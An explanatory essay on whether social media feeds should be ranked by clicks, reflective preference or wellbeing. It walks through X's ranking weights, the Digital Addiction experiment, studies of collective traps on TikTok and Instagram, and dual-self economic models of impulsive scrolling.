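# Should social media feeds rank by what users click, what they want on reflection, or what improves their wellbeing?

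## What a feed is told to maximise, and three candidate targets

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as X, Facebook, Instagram or TikTok shows a person who opens the app. The simplest kind is chronological and shows recent posts from the accounts the person follows, newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts instead. An algorithm picks a few dozen posts from a much larger pool and orders them to maximise some quantity, which is the feed's ranking target.

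Most platforms rank posts to maximise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Critics have proposed two replacements. One is reflective preference, which is what a person would endorse wanting after thinking about it, away from the moment of temptation. The other is wellbeing, which is how well a person's life goes, as measured by scales of mood, life satisfaction or mental health. The three targets can produce quite different rankings of the same posts, so anyone who builds a feed has to choose one or combine them.

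### From candidate posts to a score

A ranker first gathers candidates. X, in the description that accompanies its public code, lists two pools for its "For You" feed: posts from accounts the user follows, and posts that a model retrieves from everyone else. The ranker then gives each candidate a number and sorts by it. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) uses the term "value model" for the formula behind that number. On most platforms the formula is mainly a weighted sum of predicted probabilities:

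score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ might be the probability that this user will like this post if she sees it, and p₂ the probability that she will reply. The platform sets each weight w.

The list of predicted actions can be long. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* counted 15 in the code that X released in January 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 release, puts the number at about sixty. Some of the increase may come from X disclosing more of its code rather than predicting more actions, since the August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public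 that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

The August release also included the weights. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, −43 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post, a 1% chance that they will reply and a 0.01% chance that they will report it (these probabilities are invented). The like adds 0.05 to the post's score and the reply adds another 0.05. The report subtracts 0.0234, almost half of what the like adds, which leaves a total of 0.0766.

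The weights multiply this user's predicted probabilities, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports that the post has already collected. The weights therefore don't imply that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim that spread after the release. On JOPR's reading, X then multiplies the summed score of an author's second post by 0.625, so that one prolific account can't fill the feed, and multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75.

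The platform can check the formula's predicted probabilities against what users do. If the model gives each of a thousand posts a 10% chance of a like, about a hundred likes should follow. Records of likes and replies can't be used to check the weights in the same way, because counting a reply as ten likes rather than four reflects a judgment about what users want from the feed, or what the platform wants from its users.

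X's weights show how much a platform can change what its feed maximises. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* describes a file that a former Facebook data scientist found in the 2023 code. Taken at face value, the file counted a reply as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet. On those figures a reply was worth 54 likes, against 10 in August 2026, though the comparison is rough because the underlying models changed too. X has also added a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other, in effect betting that conversation between acquaintances is worth more than conversation between strangers.

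However, a large weight partly makes up for rarity, since people report posts so seldom that a small weight would never affect the order. Platforms also often choose between versions of a ranker with A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions and compare what they do. A team that keeps whichever weights bring people back most often is still making a judgement about what users want, but makes it when choosing the measure that decides the test rather than when setting the weights.

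### What each target assumes

Ranking by engagement depends on the economic idea of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they do. Milli and colleagues describe engagement-based rankers in these terms, since the algorithm treats a user's engagement with a post as a sign that she wanted to see it. Rankers with better behavioural data still make this assumption. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, described new models that predict viewing time more accurately and look for posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

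Ranking by reflective preference assumes that people have a more settled view of what they would like to see, that this view can differ from their momentary preference (what draws them while they scroll), and that the settled view has the better claim to count as what they want when the two conflict. The usual way to learn someone's reflective preference is to ask them in a survey, but their answer is a stated preference, which is only evidence of the reflective one because people can answer a survey as thoughtlessly as they scroll.

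Wellbeing as a target does not depend on what users want. Using it means assuming that some things are good or bad for people whatever they think of them, that a questionnaire can measure this well enough to be useful, and that the contents of a feed affect the result. Wellbeing can therefore conflict with what users want on reflection as well as with what they click. Someone may follow the news of a war every evening, feel worse for it, and decide after careful thought to continue.

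In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between revealed preferences, "normative preferences" (what users rationally prefer) and welfare. They criticise designers for treating revealed preferences as a measure of the other two.

### Three posts, three orders

The numbers in this example are invented. A ranker has three posts to order: A, a clip of someone saying something outrageous; B, news from a friend; and C, an explainer on a public question. Assume the platform knows each post's probability of being clicked, the share of users who would endorse seeing it on reflection, and its average effect on a reader's mood, measured in points on a numerical scale.

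| Post | Click probability | Share endorsing on reflection | Effect on mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, outrage clip | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| B, friend's news | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| C, explainer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |

Ranking by clicks gives the order A-B-C, ranking by reflection gives C-B-A, and ranking by mood gives B-C-A. A feed with room for only one post would therefore show a different post under each target. If a thousand people saw each post, A would get 300 clicks and C would get 100, but 200 people would endorse having seen A and 700 would endorse having seen C.

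A mixture looks like the obvious compromise, and the formula allows one: take the click probability and add the endorsement share times some weight λ. With λ below 0.375 the order stays A-B-C, exactly as if nobody had asked the users anything. Between 0.375 and 0.4 it becomes B-A-C, between 0.4 and 0.5 it becomes B-C-A, and above 0.5 the explainer goes to the top and the order is C-B-A. So a platform can truthfully announce that it takes reflection into account and still serve the same feed as before. The thing to ask about is the size of the weight. (That one band of λ reproduces the mood order is an accident of these numbers.)

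The table makes the alternatives to clicks look easier to measure than they are. A platform can record clicks on every post with almost no effort, but it has to estimate the endorsement column from the few people it asks. It's doubtful that anyone could fill in the mood column for a single post, since moods have many causes and a session contains many posts.

### The economists' case for behaviour

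Choosing one thing means giving up another. A user who spends four minutes reading an explainer gives up four minutes of something else. If she only tells a researcher that she would like more explainers, she loses nothing if it isn't true, and she may enjoy how it sounds. Economists have distrusted every measure except observed behaviour since Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote around 1900. Morewedge and colleagues think this habit does harm in algorithm design, but they accept part of the reasoning behind it. They grant that people often know they prefer one thing to another without knowing why, and that behaviour can reveal preferences nobody would have thought to ask about. For these reasons, they don't recommend replacing behaviour with stated preferences outright.

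There is a moral attraction too. A platform that ranks by what people choose doesn't have to tell them that their taste is bad.

If a user stays on an app only as long as the next post is worth more to her than whatever she would otherwise be doing, every extra minute is a gain, and a platform can infer from a longer session that she is happier. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, formalise this case, then drop the assumption by adding a second, impulsive decision-maker inside the same person (a dual-self model). They give the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that somebody will take it away.

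Like the host in that story, the platform in their model wants only what is good for its users, but it can still make them worse off. A charity would make the same mistake if it assumed that users want whatever they click on. The usual complaint about feeds, that advertising makes attention profitable for platforms, may be true, but the mistake can happen without that incentive.

The argument from cost is also weaker for feeds than for most of the things economists study. Viewing another post takes a few seconds, and the post appears without the user asking for it. What people do under such conditions depends heavily on how the options are arranged. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of retirement saving. If people save more when deductions come out of future raises than out of present income, an algorithm trained on the first arrangement would infer that people like to save, and one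 trained on the second would infer that they don't. Behaviour that requires more of the user, such as paying for a subscription, should be better evidence of what the user wants than a click is.

### Behaviorism is Not Enough

An early objection came from within recommender systems research. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* that the field had followed behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied what people do and set aside what they think. Early recommenders had relied largely on ratings that users typed in. By 2016 developers favoured clicks over ratings and A/B tests over surveys, and ignored what users said when it conflicted with what users did.

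They concede that behavioural data are plentiful and predict future behaviour very well, and that a practitioner with experience at Netflix had reported that such signals beat explicit ones "almost always". But they argue that using sales, engagement or click-through rate as the measure is a value judgement about what makes a recommendation good, and that a system that predicts clicks well has succeeded only by that standard. They take their example from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's main measure was whether people watched films, which could not distinguish a subscriber who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

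The paper's central passage is about users who say one thing and do another. Such a user may not understand her own desires, in which case the platform should ignore what she says and go by what she does. Or she may be dissatisfied with what she does and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on her past behaviour will entrench the habit she wants to lose. The same click data fit both explanations of the outrage clip, which 30% of people click and only 20% endorse. The clip belongs at the top of the feed if people enjoy it and are a little ashamed to admit it, but at the bottom if they want to stop clicking on clips like it.

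That seems to me the part of the argument that revealed preference can't absorb.

The paper is an argument, though, not an experiment, and it leaves open how often each reading is right. Ekstrand and Willemsen want to keep the click data and add what users say as a third input, alongside behavioural data and the designer's judgement.

### Divergence, measurement and authority

Disputes about feeds tend to run together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

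Whether clicks, reflection and wellbeing would rank posts differently is an empirical question. If the rankings are much the same, a platform can keep using clicks and nobody loses. There is recent evidence that they differ, at least on X. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared their "For You" feeds with the posts of accounts they had chosen to follow. X was more likely to boost posts into "For You" if they clashed with a user's values than if they fitted them. This does not show that users would reject those posts on reflection, since a person may want to read people she disagrees with.

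Surveys are noisy, few users fill them in, and wellbeing is hard to trace to a feed, so it is difficult to rank by reflection or wellbeing. These technical difficulties are no reason to think that users want what they click, though people often treat them as if they settled that question.

The remaining question is who may choose among the targets: the platform, each user for their own feed, or a public authority. Data can help whoever makes that choice, but it doesn't establish who has the right to make it. Even if a platform knew for certain that the outrage clip lowers people's mood and that most of them would rather not have seen it, it would still have to justify to its users why its staff should be the ones to move the clip down the list.

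## Testing whether people use feeds more than they want to

Time spent is the easiest measure to check for a gap between what people do on social media and what they want on reflection, because phones record minutes precisely and most people have an opinion about how many are enough. But a long session, like a click, has at least two explanations. A user may spend two and a half hours a day on her apps because she likes them that much. Or she may have a self-control problem, where she planned on one hour and still thinks the plan was right, but while scrolling she wants to see the next post more than she wants to stop.

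### Telling liking from a self-control problem

Since a survey answer costs her nothing, the better tests attach a cost to it.

One test is to have people predict their own use, pay them for accuracy, and compare their predictions with logs of their actual use. Someone who keeps exceeding her prediction is underestimating the pull of the app. However, the test misses someone who would like to spend one hour on the app but correctly predicts that she will spend two and a half.

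Researchers can identify people who use an app more than they want to by letting users set a daily cap that takes effect the next day. Someone who always does what she wants has no use for the cap, since she can simply stop. A user who sets one and turns down money to keep it must expect to want more time on the app tomorrow than she now thinks she should have. Economists call such a cap a commitment device.

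Researchers can also pay people to use an app less for a few weeks and then stop paying. How much people cut back while they are paid shows how much they value the time they give up. Their use afterwards tests for habit formation, in which using an app today raises the desire to use it later. If use returns at once to its old level, there is no habit. Habits aren't bad in themselves, since people also build skills and friendships by repetition, but they make a lapse of self-control more harmful because the lapse increases later use.

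### The *Digital Addiction* experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran all of these tests on the same people in *Digital Addiction*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. They recruited participants in March and April 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. About 3.3 million people saw an advertisement, 26,101 clicked on it, and the final analysis covers 1,933 American adults under 65 with Android phones.

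Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and they call the total social media use, although it includes browsers. At the start, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these apps, out of 333 minutes on the phone. When asked about their overall phone use, 42% of participants said it was about right, fewer than 1% said it was too little, and the rest said it was too much. Those who said it was too much wanted to cut it by a third on average.

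The researchers then assigned a random quarter of participants to a bonus and, independently, a random 60% to a tool for setting limits.

The bonus paid participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, or $2.50 per hour not spent on the apps. People offered the bonus used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. So they valued a large part of their use at less than $2.50 an hour. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take the slow return as evidence of habit formation.

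The researchers also announced the bonus three weeks before it began, to see whether people plan around their habits. Someone who does would cut down early, because a weaker habit makes it easier to use less during the paid weeks. Participants cut by only about 5 minutes a day, mostly just after the announcement, whereas a planner would have cut most just before the payments started. Excluding those early days, the response was 12% of what full foresight would produce in the researchers' model. Yet participants forecast the effects of the bonus well. They expected to cut about 52 minutes a day while it lasted and part of the cut to persist, so they seem to have known about the habit even though they behaved as if they didn't.

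The limit tool let people set a daily cap for each app, which Phone Dashboard enforced by blocking the app. Some participants could extend their time immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes first, and some couldn't extend it at all. Setting a cap was optional and unpaid, but 89% set one tight enough that it would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in place more than three weeks after the last survey. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In a choice with real money, participants gave up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for another three weeks, though about two in five would not give up anything.

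People in the control group, who had neither the bonus nor the limits, exceeded their own forecasts in every survey. The gap was only 6 minutes a day, or 4%, but it appeared even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use and paid them for accurate answers. People in this sample therefore foresaw most of their overuse, and a researcher who only compared use with forecasts would have found very little of it.

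The limit result is the strongest evidence here that people act against their own plans. People kept their caps for three months, so novelty is unlikely to explain the result. Both treatments also improved survey measures of problem use two to three times as much among people who had initially shown more interest in restricting their use. But the surveys included guidance on setting caps that matched people's stated ideal, and the authors expect that simply offering the caps would have had less effect. Participants also used about half of the saved time for other apps on their phones.

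It is still puzzling that so few people use limits outside the experiment. Only 5% of those who completed the first survey already used an app to restrict their phone time (the researchers excluded them). The usual tools may be too weak. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing generally let users override a limit immediately, when temptation is strongest. A short forced wait might be enough if the temptation passes quickly and users are then deciding whether to continue in a few minutes rather than right away. The authors are testing this with the different waiting times from the 2020 experiment, but had not published the results when the brief appeared.

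### How 24 minutes became 48

People quote this study's estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That estimate comes from a model that combines the limit result with the habit result, and nobody observed limits reducing use by that much.

In the model, a person carries a stock of habit, s, which grows with use, x, and fades over time:

next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

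Here ρ is the share of the stock that survives a three-week period. When planning ahead, the person values an hour of use at what it is worth to her. In the moment she acts as if it were worth γ dollars more, and γ is the measure of temptation. In the simpler of the authors' two versions, which gives the headline figure, her use is

x = (ξ + ζs + γ − p) / |η|

where ξ is her taste for the apps, ζ is the strength with which habit raises the value of use, p is the price (normally zero), and |η| is the rate at which extra use loses value.

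In the experiment, a price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 0.93 hours, so |η| is 2.50 / 0.93, about 2.68. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 0.405 hours, in the first three weeks. If the limits removed temptation and did nothing else, γ is 2.68 × 0.405, or $1.09 an hour. A tax of that amount would reduce use to the level people would choose in advance.

The reductions of 19 and 12 minutes that remained after the bonus ended imply a ρ of about 0.3, and that each minute of steady daily use sustains a habit that adds roughly another 0.49 of a minute. Removing the 24.3 minutes of use caused by temptation therefore also removes about 11.9 minutes caused by habit, then 5.8 more, and so on, for a total of 48 minutes, or 31% of the 153 minutes of daily use.

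About half of the headline figure is extrapolated from the habit result, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that half. If habit amplified the effect of limits, the effect should have grown over the months as the habit wore off, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. If habits do respond differently, the better estimate is the direct effect of 16%.

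Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The main estimate assumes that the limits fully corrected overuse, although participants often extended their time. The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if participants had kept to them, but the actual cut was 22 minutes. If the limits corrected only part of the overuse, the true problem is larger than estimated. Most of the paper's alternative estimates put the share above 31%, as did reweighting the sample to resemble American adults. The model also assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate, and it leaves out any effect of one person's use on another's.

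Individuals vary widely around the average of 48 minutes. In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A feed change that suits the second group could easily annoy the first.

The cost to each person is also smaller than you might expect from the extra minutes, because those minutes make little difference to people's welfare. The estimated loss is $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people gave up to have the limits. That comes to about $20 billion a year across all American users. By comparison, estimates of the value that single platforms give American users, beyond what they pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. By this accounting, people can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it.

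All of these numbers come from the first months of the pandemic in 2020, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more because of it. Short video has since spread to most platforms. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, so the study provides no direct evidence about teenagers, the subject of much of the public argument. Newer experiments are appearing slowly. The brief mentions one by Joshi, Kaur and Song, still unpublished in June 2026, in which a course on digital habits reduced the signs of addiction that college students reported.

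### Staying because others stay

People can regret the time they spend on an app even if they have no trouble with self-control. They may be there because their friends are. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes a situation in which each user is right to stay because everyone else has, even though many would prefer that the app did not exist.

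Economists usually measure what an app is worth to someone by how much they would have to pay her to leave it while everyone else stays. If being left out is unpleasant, that payment reflects both how much she likes the app and how much she dislikes exclusion. Bursztyn and colleagues wanted to compare being on the app with a world in which nobody has it.

In the summer of 2023 they tested both comparisons with American college students. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. They then answered again, assuming the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to deactivate too. Finally, they chose between leaving things as they were and having every participating student's account deactivated, including their own. The researchers varied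 the money attached to each option to find the point at which each student switched. The table gives the average values. A minus sign means that users would pay to have the deactivation happen.

| Choice, for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone, others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Leave after the others were asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |

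Under the paper's definitions, the cost of being left out is the difference between the top and bottom rows, or about $79 for TikTok. Users who said they would rather live without the platform most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying. Students who don't use TikTok also dislike its existence. The Hamilton Project's summary of the study, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), puts the average at −$43 with them included.

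The researchers repeated the exercise with navigation apps to check whether students simply liked the idea of switching off a technology company or making other people put down their phones. The value of these apps also fell when everyone had to give them up, but it stayed well above zero.

One weakness of the design is that participants may have doubted the joint deactivation would happen. It would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram users put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so disbelief probably didn't create the result. Selection bias is harder to rule out, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused may like the apps more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they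 would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The participants were also students at American colleges, and mostly women, so the average value for users in general could be above zero.

This explanation can account for some of what looks like a self-control problem. A student who says in a survey that she spends too long on Instagram may mean that she wishes everyone would spend less. But the explanation can't easily account for the people who gave up money to have their own use capped while everyone else carried on. If a student stays on Instagram because leaving alone would hurt her, a cap on her use alone would hurt her too, and she shouldn't want one.

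The two mechanisms can also work together. Allcott and colleagues point out in a 2026 brief that if one person's overuse makes the app harder for others to leave, her weak self-control helps to trap them.

The trap is harder to address by choosing a different ranking target than a self-control problem is. Even if a platform learned each user's reflective preference perfectly, one user at a time, it could still find that everyone wants to stay, because each user answers assuming that the others are there.

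### Whether to call it addiction

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in the economist's sense of habit formation combined with self-control problems. By that definition, a person can be mildly addicted to something that does her little harm. Clinicians use a stricter definition, based on a cluster of symptoms such as craving, withdrawal, loss of control, and continued use despite damage to the person's life. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, accepts gambling as a behavioural addiction because of symptoms like these. It doesn't list social media addiction, and neither does the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes.

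Estimates of how many people are addicted vary widely with the measure. In the *Digital Addiction* sample, 41% often or always had at least one of nine experiences that the authors associate with severe addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone. One experience out of nine is too low a bar for the 41% to count as a rate of addiction, and on average only 11% reported each one. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* used a questionnaire with a cut-off score and counted 18.3% of 720 young students in Madhya Pradesh, India, as addicted.

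Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44, according to Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher. While 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think that most heavy use is habit, and that people call it addiction because the press does. They counted 4,383 American news articles over three years that contained "social media addiction" and 50 that contained "social media habit".

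They also think the word "addiction" does harm. In a second sample of 824 users, those they prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. This may affect how to read the *Digital Addiction* experiment, where everyone in both the treatment and control groups answered 16 questions about signs of addiction before the researchers offered any limits. Because both groups answered them, the questions can't directly explain the difference between the groups, but they may have made people more willing to accept a limit.

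Gunschera et al. (2026) object more generally to calling people addicted because their answers look like those of drug users. They argue that researchers who do this risk treating normal behaviour as illness and may overlook the mental processes that keep the harmful cases going.

Critics of the platforms reply that feeds resemble gambling in how they work, not only in how users answer a questionnaire. Like a betting app, a feed is available at every hour, and its makers constantly refine it with A/B tests. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points at which a person might stop. In thousands of lawsuits, plaintiffs now accuse platforms of deliberately making their products addictive. Platforms can answer that people spend time on things they enjoy, that most participants in the 2020 experiment thought their phones made their lives better, and that a feature can be popular without being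 addictive.

Allcott and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide between these claims for each feature. They call a feature addictive if people use it when it is there but would rather not have it if they could choose in advance. They call it merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend, so usage data can't distinguish them, and Allcott and colleagues say research that could is still needed.

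Whether anyone meets the clinical standard matters for treatment, and perhaps in court, but much less for choosing what a feed should maximise. A user who stays twenty minutes longer than she planned every evening has no disorder, but a ranker that treats those minutes as a measure of what she wants will still be wrong. Anderson and Wood's result doesn't contradict this, since a habit can be as unwelcome as an addiction.

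### Minutes on the app and the order of posts

None of these experiments changed what a feed showed. Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not the posts on the screen, and the TikTok and Instagram study dealt with whole accounts. A user who wants to spend 105 minutes a day instead of 153 might be happy with the posts at the top of her feed and wish only that she had stopped sooner, while another might be content with the time she spends but want different posts.

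The limits that participants chose give reason to doubt that ranking causes all overuse. After Facebook, participants restricted web browsers most, ahead of YouTube and Instagram. People do read ranked feeds in browsers, but a browser has no single feed of its own, and participants still wanted to use it less. A chronological feed might also tempt people to spend more time on it than they planned.

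Making shorter sessions the goal would also be a mistake. A platform could cut average daily use by 48 minutes without helping anyone, just by ranking posts badly enough to bore people.

The same tests could be applied to the ranking itself. A platform could randomly assign users to an engagement-ranked feed or an alternative, offer everyone the same tool for limiting their use, and see which group sets tighter limits and pays more to keep them. If the group with the engagement-ranked feed does, the ranking is part of the reason people use the feed more than they want to.

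## Modelling a user who wants two different things

A person who gives up money to limit her own app use wants one thing when she sets the limit and another when she reaches it. Economists have modelled such conflicts since the 1950s, mostly to explain how people save, and Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to feeds in 2022. Their model shows when longer sessions are a bad sign and what else a platform would need to know to recognise those cases.

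### From Christmas clubs to the dual-self model

Many Americans put money into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for years paid no interest and seemed worse than an ordinary account in every way. This is puzzling in standard consumer theory, where a person can't gain by removing her own options. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) explained the clubs' popularity by treating a person as an organisation with one planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, one for each period, who care only about consumption in their own period. The planner and the doers have different interests, as an employer and staff do, and a savings club is one way for the planner to restrain the doers.

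Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, gave the self in each period a bias towards the present, with no separate planner. Benefits now count in full, benefits one period away count βδ times as much, benefits two periods away count βδ² times as much, and so on. δ measures ordinary patience and is close to 1, while β further reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, gives the example of someone choosing between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute one in an hour. With β at 0.6, and δ too close to 1 to matter over an hour, the later massage is worth only 12 minutes to her, so she takes the 15 now. If the same choice is a week away, β reduces the value of both massages, to 9 and 12, and she prefers to wait for the longer one. Laibson's consumers foresee these reversals, so they want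 their money locked away.

Levine and Fudenberg (2006) argued in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* that a single model with two selves can account for such reversals. The model also explains why people find temptation harder to resist when they have something else on their minds.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, offer an alternative with only one self, whose preferences never change but who pays a cost to resist temptation. They imagine a woman choosing a restaurant in the morning, when she would rather have a vegetarian lunch, knowing that she will crave a hamburger at noon. If u is what a dish is worth to her and t is its pull at lunchtime, a menu is worth

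(highest u + t on the menu) − (highest t on the menu)

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and no pull, and the hamburger has a u of 4 and a pull of 4. She orders the vegetarian dish because its total of 10 is higher than the hamburger's total of 8, but resisting the hamburger takes away 4, so the menu is worth 6 to her. A restaurant without hamburgers would be worth 10. If the hamburger's pull were 8, its total would be 12, so she would eat it, and the menu would be worth 4.

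On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, a user who makes an effort to scroll past an outrage clip is worse off for having seen it, but the platform records only that she didn't click. Kleinberg and colleagues' feed model leaves out this harm because its user never resists an impulse. She has already moved on to the next post before she has made her slower judgement.

### One session, item by item

The user in the model sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item she wants is worth v to her on average, but to see it she gives up W, the value she would have got from spending the same time elsewhere. So she gains an average of v − W per item for as long as she wants to be there.

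After each item, her reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. On average, she therefore wants 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the span of the content.

Her impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. With probability p the item appeals to it, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call p the content's moreishness, after the word for food that makes you want one more bite. Impulse makes no difference while she still wants to stay. Once she has had enough, it keeps her there for an average of p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p), further items. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two parts of the session together gives

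session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the second formula is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Let W be 1 and v be 1.2, so an item she wants is worth a fifth more than whatever else she might be doing.

| p (moreishness) | q (span) | Session length | Utility |
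|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 items | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 items | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.9 | 12 items | 0 |
| 0 | 10/11 | 11 items | 2.2 |

When p is 0, sessions get longer only because the user wants more, as in the change from the first row to the last. In the second row, the session also grows from 10 items to 11, but she didn't want the extra item and her utility halves. A platform that measures only session length records 11 items in both cases. More precise measurement wouldn't help, because the two feeds produce the same average session length. If p rises above 2/3, the user quits.

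### What the platform can vary

A platform can't observe p, q or v, or set them directly. It chooses features such as topic, length or format, and each choice produces some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations a platform can produce. The shape of that set determines whether longer sessions mean happier users.

Suppose the platform can change only p. Sessions lengthen as p rises, until the user would rather not come at all. A platform that maximises session length will therefore settle on p = 2/3, where a visit is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length this way reduces the value of a visit to zero for any fixed q and v, provided v is greater than W. The platform sees a series of successful changes followed by a sudden loss, when a user who had been spending more and more time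 on the app goes "cold turkey".

Content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v rises with p, as in v = 1.2 + 0.4p, moving p from 0 to 0.5 now raises utility from 2 to 3 and lengthens the session from 10 items to 11. Past that point utility falls, but sessions keep growing, to about 15.4 items at p = 0.84, where utility reaches zero. The platform would have served its user best by stopping at p = 0.5, but it could not identify that point from its records of session length.

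Maximising engagement can also reduce utility for users who have no self-control problem. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever maximising engagement and maximising utility lead to different content, the engaging content has either a higher p, or a higher q together with a lower v. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. With p at 0, ten items worth 1.2 each give a utility of 2, while fifteen items worth 1.1 each give 1.5. A user offered the fifteen-item feed wants to see all of it, so experiments with commitment devices would not detect her loss.

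In other feeds engagement is a reasonable target. If no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, maximising session length costs the user little. Suppose p never exceeds a, and v never strays further than b from some typical value v₀. Then the loss is at most

2b × (length of the best session) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

If a = 0.05, b = 0.02, v₀ = 1.2 and the best session has ten items, the worst case is 0.46, compared with a utility of about 2. The small differences in value account for 0.40 of this because they add up over ten items.

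This is why Kleinberg and colleagues add a salad bowl to their story of the party host and the potato chips. The host can safely keep refilling the salad, and a good host wouldn't ban chips either. In a poster on the paper, they give online counterparts. The most-viewed calculus tutorial may well be the best one, but clickbait can get many views and be worth little to the people who open it.

### Using a small amount of extra data

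Because survey answers are scarce, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out what kind of content a feed has, and then deciding how far to trust engagement. A platform could survey some users in each A/B test to see whether the changes that lengthen sessions also leave people more satisfied. If so, it can keep learning from its behavioural data; otherwise, it should rely on those data less.

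The comparison has to be between versions of the feed, because comparing long sessions with short ones on the same feed can give the wrong answer. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a formula for the expected utility of a session of any given length. For the feed in the second row of the table, it gives −0.19 for a session of four items, 0.53 for ten and 2.5 for twenty. Most long sessions on this feed are long because the user kept wanting more, so they have higher utility. Removing the pull of the content would still double average utility, from 1 to 2, but a platform that saw only the pattern across sessions might conclude that the pull did no harm.

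The opposite pattern, in which satisfaction rises with session length and then declines, is better evidence. If p is greater than q, the longest sessions consist mostly of impulse, and utility eventually falls as sessions lengthen. A platform that sees this pattern can infer that its content is valuable but also very moreish.

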